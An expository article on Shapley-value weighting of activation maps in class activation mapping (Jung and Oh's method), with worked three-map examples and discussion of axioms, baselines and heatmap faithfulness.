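# Shapley Values as Weights for Activation Maps in Class Activation Mapping, and Whether the Heatmaps Are Faithful

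## Background: activation maps, class activation mapping and the Shapley value

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a family of techniques for explaining an image classifier's output for a particular picture. A CAM method produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlights the parts of the picture that counted towards a chosen class, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". It builds the heatmap from activation maps, which are grids of numbers that the classifier computes while processing the picture. The method multiplies each grid by a weight and adds the results. Some methods take these weights from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. The rule's strong claim to fairness in dividing money does not show that it makes a heatmap a better record of what the classifier relied on, which is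 harder to establish.

CAM methods are popular. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) collected 57 papers since 2016 that produce, refine or analyse CAM-style maps, excluding those that only use one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that pathology researchers use CAM widely, but mostly for quick qualitative checks rather than as a quantitative or regulatory standard.

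### From picture to class score

A convolutional neural network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by those in the patch underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The resulting grid for one filter, or channel, is an activation map.

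The next layer applies its own filters to all the maps from the layer before, so its maps can respond to combinations of edges and textures. Maps in later layers can respond to things like ears or wheels. The maps also get smaller and more numerous along the way. VGG-16, an older network that CAM researchers often test on, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells at its last convolutional layer. The layer whose maps go into the heatmap is called the target layer, and the part of the network after it is called the head. The head turns the maps into a class score for each class. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

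Each cell in these small grids corresponds to a place in the picture because each filter visits the positions in order. The top left of the map comes from the top left of the picture, and if the dog moves to the right, the activity it causes moves right too. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, where they treated each map as a record of where some visual pattern is present.

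The match is rough, though. The region of the picture that can affect a cell is called its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derived formulas for its size and location in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. For ResNet-50, another common network, their software library gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. A single cell can therefore in principle depend on the whole of a 224-pixel picture. In practice, the middle of the field affects the cell far more than the edges do. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof that in many cases the influence falls off from the centre as a Gaussian, which makes the effective field much smaller than the theoretical one. A hot cell therefore marks only an approximate region of the picture, and some of what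 made it hot may lie outside that region.

### One formula and many ways to set the weights

Most CAM methods share a formula. Write Aₖ for the k-th activation map of the target layer and wₖ for its weight for the chosen class:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ )

The software adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

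Changing the weights can move the hottest cell of a heatmap to the opposite corner, even when the activation maps stay the same. In an example with two 2 by 2 maps, the first has 3 and 2 in its top row and zeros below, and the second has 0 and 1 in its top row and 0 and 4 below. With weights of 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 6 and 3 on top and 0 and −4 below. ReLU sets the −4 to 0, rescaling divides by 6, and the hottest cell is at the top left. If both weights are 1 instead, the sum is 3 and 3 on top and 0 and 4 below, and the hottest cell is at the bottom right.

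In the original CAM the weights come ready-made, because Zhou and colleagues restricted the head. It consists of global average pooling, which replaces each activation map by the average of its cells, and then a single linear layer, which multiplies each average by a learned number and adds up the products. Leaving out a constant term, the class score is

score = Σₖ wₖ · (average of Aₖ over all positions) = average over all positions of ( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ )

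The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, and the expression in its brackets is the heatmap. Zhou and colleagues used no ReLU, so their map was the class score broken down by position, using the layer's learned weights.

Class activation mapping requires a network with a simple head, so a more elaborate head has to be removed and the network retrained. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, whose error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. They had to add two convolutional layers to reduce it to 44.9%.

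Grad-CAM removed the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score at a cell is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly, and one backward pass through the head gives it for every cell at once. The weight of a map is the average of the gradients over its Z cells:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂(score)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

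Grad-CAM works for any head that gradients can flow through. When the head is average pooling plus one linear layer, the gradient in every cell of a map equals the CAM weight divided by Z, and rescaling the heatmap removes the factor 1/Z. CAM is therefore a special case of Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets already have this kind of head, so the two methods produce identical heatmaps on their last convolutional layer.

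Selvaraju and colleagues also added the ReLU because they thought negative cells probably belonged to other classes. Without it, Grad-CAM failed to place a correct box around the object in 74.98% of pictures, up from 59.65%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but it has no direct bearing on what the network used, since evidence against a class is also part of the score.

A gradient measures only the effect of a small change from the current state. If the head's response to a map has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even where removing the map would lower the score sharply. This problem, known as saturation, led researchers to try other weights. Score-CAM masks the picture with each activation map in turn and uses the resulting score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM sets one map at a time to zero and uses the fraction by which the score drops as the weight.

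Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, explained that so much effort went into the weights because the activation maps are fixed for a given image and model, so the weights alone determine how good the heatmap is. They objected that most existing weights rested on heuristics, with no stated standard for what a good weight should satisfy. Their argument assumes that the target layer is already chosen and that each map gets a single weight. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM drops the second assumption by multiplying each cell of a map by its own gradient. Within the common formula, however, Jung and Oh are right that only the weights are left to choose, and they proposed the Shapley value as a standard for choosing them.

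### The Shapley value

Suppose a baker working alone makes $60 a day and a driver working alone makes $20. If the driver delivers the baker's bread, together they make $120 a day. How should they split the $120?

Suppose the baker and the driver join the business one at a time, and we credit each with the increase in takings when they join. If the baker comes first, the baker adds $60 and the driver another $60. If the driver comes first, the driver adds $20 and the baker $100. We have no reason to favor either order, so we average the two, which gives the baker $80 and the driver $40. Each gets what they could earn alone plus half of the extra $40 they earn by working together.

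For n players, write v(S) for the payoff of a coalition S, meaning the amount that S earns when only its members are present. For an order R in which all n players might arrive, let P be the set of players who come before player i. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders R of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the description is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The payoff change depends on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they came, so one can group the orders by coalition:

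φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Grouping the orders by S helps with small games, but 512 players still form 2⁵¹² coalitions, far too many to try.

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable convention among several. What gives the rule its standing is a uniqueness theorem, which Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, states with four axioms:

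- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the payoff of everyone together minus the payoff of nobody. In the bakery, $80 and $40 make $120, and an empty bakery earns nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- **Dummy player.** Someone whose arrival never changes the payoff of any coalition gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in the two. The baker's share of a weekend is Saturday's share plus Sunday's.

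The Shapley value satisfies all four, and no other rule does. (Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives it, has three entries, because its version of efficiency already takes care of dummy players.)

Applying the Shapley value to a classifier requires choosing the players and the payoff. Jung and Oh make each activation map a player and the class score the payoff, and they justify the result by three related properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Cai makes each position in the grid a player. The theorem holds for either game and gives no reason to prefer one, because it only concerns how to divide a payoff once the game is given.

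### Faithful, well placed or persuasive

People want a heatmap to do at least three things: show what the model used, highlight the object, and make sense to the viewer. Papers on CAM often treat success at one as success at another.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the first of these, faithfulness, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to heatmaps. The worst case it describes is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

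A heatmap can be faithful to the model without covering the object. Draelos and Carin argue that if a model recognises trains by the tracks, a correct explanation must highlight the tracks. That heatmap will overlap poorly with the train, so it will score badly if heatmaps are graded by overlap. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more even test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is some evidence that the heatmaps had shown something the model relied on, which a heatmap covering the white coat would have hidden.

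The three qualities can conflict. In an experiment by Draelos and Carin, the less faithful of two methods did better on both overlap with the object and human approval. They used networks whose head is a single linear layer without pooling. For such a head, the contribution of each grid position to the class score can be calculated exactly. HiResCAM computes exactly that, so its perfect result in their comparison is true by construction. Grad-CAM's heatmaps departed from the exact contributions in all 20 object classes. Yet they overlapped slightly better with the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on a ResNet-34 variant), and crowd workers who saw the two side by side for 250 image-class pairs more often called Grad-CAM the more focused on the object in 18 of the 20 classes. For sofas the votes were 80% to 13%.

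Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from localization. They covered patches of the picture one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. That may be true, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and covering patches is only one way to test what a model uses. According to Cai, the ability to locate objects has been mistaken for the ability to explain in several later CAM methods. In pathology, one recommended check on a heatmap is to compare it with a pathologist's annotations. This can show that the heatmap highlights the tumour, but not whether the model used it.

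Researchers disagree about how to establish faithfulness. Draelos and Carin hold that the only way is to prove it for a given type of model, and they could do so only for heads with one linear layer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They reject human judgement as the measure because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. For networks with more complicated heads, researchers therefore have to rely on experiments, which usually mask part of the image and record how the class probability changes. Eshghi and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still run these experiments under different protocols, and they list uncertain faithfulness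 among the recurring gaps of the group of methods that includes the Shapley-based ones.

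## Activation maps as players: the game, its axioms and a worked example

The Shapley value divides a class score among activation maps using a payoff for every coalition of maps, including those that never occur when the network runs normally. Jung and Oh obtain these payoffs by switching individual maps on or off.

### A switch for every map

The network turns an image into N activation maps at the target layer. Each map k has a binary variable a′ₖ. If a′ₖ = 1, the map keeps its values, and if a′ₖ = 0, zeros replace them. Jung and Oh justify the zeros by pointing out that a map of zeros adds nothing to the heatmap. The head then computes a class score from the resulting maps. This score is the payoff F(S), where S is the set of maps that keep their values.

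The aim is to approximate the head's behaviour with a much simpler formula, the explanation model:

g(a′) = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ · a′ₖ

The constant α₀ is the score with every map off, F(∅), and each map that is on adds its own fixed amount αₖ, no matter which other maps are on. Jung and Oh set αₖ to the Shapley value of map k, using the coalition formula from the previous section with the N maps as players and F as the payoff. α₁ to α_N are then the weights in the CAM formula.

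Jung and Oh call them the SHAP values of the activation maps. The term, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). In Lundberg and Lee's game, the players are input features, such as a patient's symptoms or a patch of pixels, and the payoff is the model's expected output given only the features in the coalition. Jung and Oh keep the Shapley rule but use a different payoff, the score when absent maps are set to zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call a payoff that replaces absent features with one fixed stand-in a "single-reference value". They consider the payoff function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

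### Three maps and six orders

Take a layer that produces three maps of 2 by 2 cells. Read row by row, they are

A₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0), A₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1), A₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Their totals are s₁ = 4, s₂ = 2 and s₃ = 1. The head computes the class score from these totals:

F = min(4, s₁ + s₂) + s₃

We can think of A₁ and A₂ as fur detectors whose combined contribution the head caps at 4. A₃ responds to something else, such as a collar, and the head adds its contribution in full. With all three maps on, the score is min(4, 6) + 1 = 5, and with all of them off it is 0.

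Three maps can come on in six orders. Each map gets credit for the rise in the score at the moment it comes on:

| Order | A₁ adds | A₂ adds | A₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **1** | **1** |

The Shapley weights are therefore 3, 1 and 1, which add up to the score of 5. A₃ adds 1 in every order. The two fur maps, A₁ and A₂, overlap, so the later one adds less than it would alone. If A₁ comes first, the evidence for fur reaches the cap and A₂ adds nothing. If A₂ comes first, it adds 2, and A₁ can then add only 2 more. Averaged over all orders, each fur map adds 1 less than it would alone.

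A₂ has a weight of 1 even though switching it off alone leaves the score at 5. The Shapley value averages a map's contribution over many hypothetical cases, including those where A₁ is absent and A₂ would matter. The weight therefore does not measure the effect of deleting one map from the network as it stands.

### Linear in the maps or in their presence

Apart from the ReLU, a CAM heatmap is a linear combination of the activation maps, so Jung and Oh find it "reasonable to assume" that the explanation model is linear in the switches.

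This step is weaker than it sounds, because the linearity of the heatmap is no evidence that the head is linear. The heatmap is linear in the maps because the CAM formula adds them up, and it does so for any head. But g has to approximate the class score, and the head that computes this score may combine the maps in any way. In the example, g predicts a score of 3 with only A₁ on, but the head returns 4. The prediction is also 1 too low for A₂ alone, for A₁ with A₃ and for A₂ with A₃. It is correct for the other four coalitions, including the full one.

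CAM's linearity is a good reason to want an additive explanation, because a CAM heatmap needs one number per activation map and an additive model provides exactly that. But it gives no reason to expect the explanation to be accurate.

An additive explanation is accurate for every coalition only if each player adds the same amount whoever else is present. Game theorists call such a game inessential, as Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, explain. A linear head always produces one. In their supplement, Jung and Oh write such a head as

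F = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

where W holds the head's learned numbers and b is a constant. Switching on map k adds Σᵢⱼ Wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) to the score in every order, so this sum is also its Shapley weight. (Jung and Oh prove the equality up to a constant factor κ. The factor is 1, because it is the sum of the fractions in the Shapley formula, and these are shares of all the orders.) ResNets have linear heads, so for them the assumption holds exactly.

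Even then, a map's learned weight differs from its Shapley weight, which is the coefficient of the map's presence. The head of the original CAM is average pooling followed by a linear layer. Suppose two maps both have a learned weight of 2, so CAM weights them equally, but in this picture the first averages 3 and the second 0.5. Switching on the first adds 6 to the score and switching on the second adds 1, so their Shapley weights are 6 and 1. The learned weight is the score per unit of activation, and the Shapley weight is that number multiplied by the map's average activation in this picture.

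Jung and Oh ran their main experiments on VGG-16, whose head has a few non-linear steps. Figures in their supplement indicate roughly how far its game is from additive, although they published them to show how many random orders are needed for stable weights. They repeatedly computed the weights from a single random order and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. In an additive game the similarity would always be 1, because every order gives the same weights. The average was 0.876 for 100 ImageNet pictures, but only 0.384 for PASCAL VOC and 0.444 for COCO, two collections of photographs that often show several objects. In those two collections, then, what a map adds depends heavily on which maps are already on, and a single weight per map leaves out most of that dependence.

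Kumar and colleagues show that this kind of averaging can hide interactions between inputs. They compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point where all three inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and average 0, each gets a Shapley value of 1 in both models, although in the second model x₂ and x₃ have no effect without each other. In another example, an admissions rule depends on gender and department. For one applicant, both get a Shapley value of 0, because each raises the output when it is added first and lowers it by the same amount when it is added second. An activation map could likewise get a weight of 0, and so disappear from the heatmap, even though switching it off would change the class score.

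They propose reporting a Shapley residual next to each Shapley value. The residual is zero when a player adds the same amount to every coalition. In the three-map example, only A₃ would have a residual of zero. The nonzero residuals of A₁ and A₂ would warn a reader that the weights 3 and 1 depend on an interaction.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Many additive formulas could determine the α's. Jung and Oh choose the Shapley value because of three properties that Lundberg and Lee set out for explanations in general. XGrad-CAM had already brought axioms to CAM in 2020. Its weights satisfy its own two axioms only as far as possible, and its derivation covers only networks that use ReLU.

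Lundberg and Lee write f for the model, x for the input and x′ for a list of M ones and zeros that records which features the input contains. A function hₓ turns any such list z′ back into an input, replacing absent features with some stand-in, and fₓ(z′) is short for f(hₓ(z′)). An explanation is additive if it has the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ. They found that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, have this form.

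**Local accuracy** requires that the explanation match the model on the input itself:

f(x) = g(x′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ x′ᵢ

If φ₀ is the model's output when everything is absent, the attributions add up to the model's output minus φ₀. For maps, this means that α₁ + … + α_N = F(all maps) − F(∅), which in the example is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 − 0. The property constrains g only on the full coalition and, through φ₀, the empty one, so g can satisfy it and still be wrong about half of the coalitions in the example.

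**Missingness** requires that an absent feature get no attribution:

x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0

The missingness axiom has no effect on activation maps. When we explain the network's output for an image, every map is on, so every entry of x′ is 1 and the axiom's condition is never met. Lundberg and Lee included missingness to extend the game theory to models whose input may lack some features.

A filter that detects nothing in a picture may produce a map of all zeros. The dummy-player axiom gives this map a weight of 0, because flipping its switch never changes the score. Missingness doesn't apply, because the map is still a player and its switch is on.

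**Consistency** concerns two models, f and f′. If

f′ₓ(z′) − f′ₓ(z′ without i) ≥ fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′ without i) for every z′

then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). In words, if feature i adds at least as much to every coalition in the new model as it did in the old one, its attribution must not fall.

For activation maps, the two models are two heads that receive the same maps. Suppose retraining raises the cap in the example from 4 to 5. After A₂, map A₁ now adds 3 instead of 2, and after A₁, map A₂ adds 1 instead of 0. All other contributions, including those of A₃, stay the same. The Shapley weights become 3.5, 1.5 and 1, so none has fallen. A rule that gave each map its percentage of the total would fail here, because the share of A₃ would drop from 1/5 to 1/6 although A₃ adds the same amount as before.

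Consistency is a condition on how a rule for computing weights behaves across all possible heads, so a single set of weights or a single heatmap is not enough to check it.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis at the University of Amsterdam, works out how these properties relate to game theory. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Consistency corresponds to strong monotonicity, which is not one of the four classical axioms from the previous section. It comes from a theorem that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985: the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity thus takes over the work of the dummy-player and linearity axioms. Missingness has no counterpart, since everyone in a cooperative game is a player.

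### Why one rule remains

The three-map example is small enough to show how Young's conditions uniquely determine the Shapley values. Its payoff is the sum of four terms: 4 if A₁ is on, 2 if A₂ is on, 1 if A₃ is on, and −2 if A₁ and A₂ are both on.

Consistency implies that a map gets the same weight under two heads if it adds the same amounts under both, because the condition applies in both directions. Suppose some rule satisfies local accuracy, consistency and symmetry.

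1. A map that never changes the score gets 0. It adds what it would add under a head that always returns zero. Under that head all maps are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their weights equal, and local accuracy makes them add up to 0.
2. A₃ gets 1. It adds what it would add under a head that contained only the term for A₃. Under that head the other two maps get 0 by step 1, so A₃ gets the whole score of 1.
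3. A₁ gets 3. Start with a head that contains only the −2 term. A₃ gets 0, and A₁ and A₂ are interchangeable, so they get −1 each. Now put back the 4 for A₁. What A₂ adds has not changed, so it keeps its −1. The full score is now 2, which leaves 3 for A₁. The terms still missing do not involve A₁, so its weight is also 3 under the original head.
4. A₂ gets what remains of the 5, which is 1.

The same reasoning works for any number of maps and any head, because every payoff function splits into terms of this kind.

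Steps 1 and 3 use symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee's theorem names only local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They left symmetry out because they mistakenly believed that consistency implied it, and Jung and Oh repeat the claim. Van Batenburg gives a simple counterexample, a rule that always uses the same order of the features and credits each feature with whatever it adds in that order. The credits always add up correctly, and a feature that adds more to every coalition also adds more in the chosen order. The rule therefore has all three properties, but it is not the Shapley value. In van Batenburg's illustration, two features give 1 each alone and 3 together. The fixed-order rule gives 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second, although they differ only in their place in the order. The Shapley value gives each 1.5.

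In the three-map example, a fixed order gives weights of either (4, 0, 1) or (2, 2, 1). Mixtures of orders with unequal probabilities also have the three properties, so infinitely many rules have them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) covers this wider family under the name random-order values. Within this family, only the Shapley value also satisfies anonymity, the requirement that the players' labels make no difference.

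The gap weakens Jung and Oh's argument only a little. The channels of a layer are numbered arbitrarily and computed in parallel, so it is hard to think of a reason why channel 17 should always come before channel 18. Adding symmetry to the list of axioms restores the uniqueness result. However, Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that every method other than the Shapley value must violate local accuracy or consistency no longer holds.

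van Batenburg also found a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula, which combines the factorials for coalitions without feature i with a sum over coalitions that include it. In a case with three features, one of them absent, the printed formula gives attributions that add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. Jung and Oh's paper has the correct factorials, so their weights are unaffected.

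Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people find this way of sharing credit natural. They told volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about three men who together earned $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answered correctly. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and the volunteers had to divide the $5. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0. This game resembles the capped head, since the second man's effort largely duplicates the first man's. Here and in a second task, about a sickness score, the volunteers' answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the attributions of other methods. However, the volunteers knew the rules of the game, so their answers support the Shapley value as a fair way to divide a known payoff but have no bearing on whether blanking out activation maps is a good way to find out what a network relies on.

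### Filters as players in a whole network

The year before Jung and Oh's paper appeared, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made convolutional filters the players of a Shapley game, but for a different purpose. They wanted to know which filters a network needs to work at all, so their players are the filters of every layer together, 17,216 in the image classifier Inception-v3. The payoff is the whole network's performance, such as its accuracy on a batch of pictures. To remove a filter, they fix its output at its average over a set of validation pictures. This blocks the information passing through the filter but keeps the typical level of the signal, which setting the output to zero would not do. They do not retrain the network afterwards.

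Accuracy on a test set is an average over pictures, so by the linearity axiom, a filter's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its values for getting each picture right. Ghorbani and Zou note that several hospitals could therefore each compute the values on their own patients and combine them without sharing any data.

Computing exact Shapley values for 17,216 players is infeasible, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. They stop going through an order once they have removed so many filters that the network no longer works, and they keep sampling only for filters that may or may not be among the most important. Each shortcut reduces computation by roughly a factor of ten.

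Inception-v3 depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Many of the hundred most important filters were in early layers and responded to simple features such as brightness or vertical stripes. When the payoff was the network's ability to recognise one class, the most important filters were more often in deep layers. One for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with bare arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

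Removing filters with negative values can also repair a network. Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet model to recognise gender from photographs of celebrities, and it correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in a more balanced test set. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack with subtly altered pictures from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were gone could still design a new attack.

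These experiments test the values by removing filters, which is also how Ghorbani and Zou compute them, so methods based on removal have an advantage. But leave-one-out, which scores each filter by the drop in performance when only that filter is removed, is also based on removal, and it was worse at finding the critical filters for a class. Measuring a filter's effect in many different coalitions therefore seems to help. The three-map example shows why it might, since leave-one-out gives A₂ a value of zero because A₁ compensates for its removal.

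Ghorbani and Zou also raise an objection that applies to Jung and Oh's game. They reject treating the filters of a single layer as input features because this ignores interactions with filters in other layers. The objection is sound for ranking all the filters in a network, but weaker for a CAM heatmap, which has to come from the maps of one layer. The later layers are part of the head, so the payoff already includes their response to each coalition. The game leaves out the earlier layers, so a map's weight reflects what the head does with the map but not how the network produced it.

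Later work on Shapley values for neurons has mostly changed the payoff. In *HINT* (2022), the payoff is how well a classifier can recognise a concept using a given set of neurons. The paper argues that the classifier's learned weights would measure contributions only if the neurons were independent, which they generally are not. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses changes in the network's loss, a measure of its error, as the payoff. It labels neurons whose values exceed a threshold "excitable" and uses them to guide the search for inputs on which the network fails. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) returns to overall performance as the payoff and uses the values to decide which neurons to cut to make a network smaller.

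## What the axioms leave open: the absent map, the score and the layer

The Shapley value is unique only once the game is specified, and specifying the game is most of the effort in applying it to a classifier. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared several methods that all use the Shapley value to explain a single prediction. They consider the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a defence of these methods, because the methods can give very different results for the same model.

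When activation maps are the players, someone still has to choose what values replace an absent map, which output is the payoff, and which layer supplies the maps.

### Zeros or averages

Jung and Oh justify using zeros for an absent map because zeros add nothing to the heatmap, but a map of zeros can still affect the head, which computes the payoff. If a filter detects fur, a map of zeros indicates a picture with no fur, which may be strong evidence for another class.

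The obvious alternative to filling an absent map with zeros is to use its average over many pictures. In the three-map example, the fur maps A₁ and A₂ have totals of 4 and 2, the collar map A₃ has a total of 1, and the score is min(4, s₁ + s₂) + s₃. With zeros for absent maps, the weights were 3, 1 and 1. If the totals instead average 1, 2 and 2 over the training pictures and absent maps take their average values, switching on A₁ raises the fur total from 3 to 6, but the cap limits the gain in score to 1. Switching on A₂ changes nothing because its total equals its average. Switching on A₃ lowers its total from 2 to 1. The weights become 1, 0 and −1, and the bottom row of the heatmap, which was positive before, goes dark.

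Both sets of weights are correct, but they divide up the difference between the score of 5 and different baselines. With zeros for the absent maps, the baseline is a blank layer that scores 0, so the weights add up to 5. They add up to 0 with averages, because a typical layer also scores 5.

The difference remains even with a linear head. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) works out the linear case. A feature with coefficient β and value x gets β · (x − average of x), whereas with a zero baseline it would get β · x. The two maps in the previous section each had a learned weight of 2, and their average activations were 3 and 0.5, so their Shapley weights were 6 and 1. If the first map also averages 3 over the training pictures, its weight drops to 0. If the second averages 0.1 over those pictures,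 its weight drops only to 0.8, more than the first map's.

"Average" is ambiguous. Ghorbani and Zou used a filter's average over a set of pictures. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats positions as players and sets absent positions to the average of the whole activation map. If the players were maps and the head started with average pooling, this second choice would give every map a weight of 0, because replacing every cell of a map with the map's own average leaves the pooled value unchanged.

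Replacing an absent map with zeros is most natural when the maps come straight out of a ReLU, where 0 is the lowest possible value. Cai notes that the maps of EfficientNet and Swin Transformers, two newer kinds of image classifier, can contain negative values. Zero is not the lowest possible value in those maps.

Sundararajan and Najmi see the free choice of baseline as useful. Someone who has been refused a loan may want an explanation that covers only what they can change, and if the baseline applicant is the same age, age gets no credit. They admit that sometimes no baseline is compelling, in which case one can average the results over many baselines. I expect image classification to be such a case more often than not, but anyone who presents a heatmap should at least state its baseline.

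### Coalitions that no photograph produces

Adding 512 maps one at a time in random order goes through 513 coalitions, including the empty one. Only the last, with every map on, is a state that the picture produced. If two fur detectors always respond together in real photographs, the head was never trained on a coalition with one of them on and the other at zero, but its output for that coalition still goes into the average.

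Kumar and colleagues make this objection to all methods that fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. Their example is a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, where x₃ is always the product of the other two. Substituting another value for x₃ creates an input that could not exist. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this problem by building models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones an explanation method generates, so that the resulting explanations looked fair. Five years later, *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing Shapley values, repeats the objection that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

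Artificial coalitions of activation maps are a problem only if the head is non-linear, because only then can a map's contribution differ between an artificial coalition and a plausible one.

The usual remedy is to fill in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones, which is the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition. This requires a separate distribution for each coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes these distributions as typically unknown, so researchers have to approximate them. Doing so for 512 maps would be a large modelling project, and the explanation would then depend on a second model as well as the classifier.

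Sundararajan and Najmi object that Shapley values based on conditional expectations can assign credit to features the model does not use. One example is the function y², with data in which the pair x = 5, y = 5 is very rare while (1, 1) and (1, 2) are common. The output is 25 for the rare pair and about 2.5 on average. Knowing either x or y identifies the pair, so each gets half of the 22.5 difference, although the function does not depend on x. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables, the other seven all got non-zero attributions.

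Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional Shapley values give every feature the same share of the credit if every feature value in a data set is unique. Knowing any one feature then identifies the example, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, and averaging over orders makes the shares equal. Activation maps are grids of continuous numbers, and two photographs almost never produce the same one. Conditional Shapley values computed directly from the training pictures would therefore give all 512 maps equal weights. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the effect, but they could not say how close the values should be.

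Some researchers defend crediting an unused feature that is a proxy for a used one, for instance in an audit for discrimination. That makes sense when the aim is to find what information reaches a decision. But a faithful heatmap should show what the network used, so a map that the head ignores should get no credit. This favours a fixed baseline, even though it creates artificial coalitions. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between crediting unused features and relying on artificial coalitions a catch-22.

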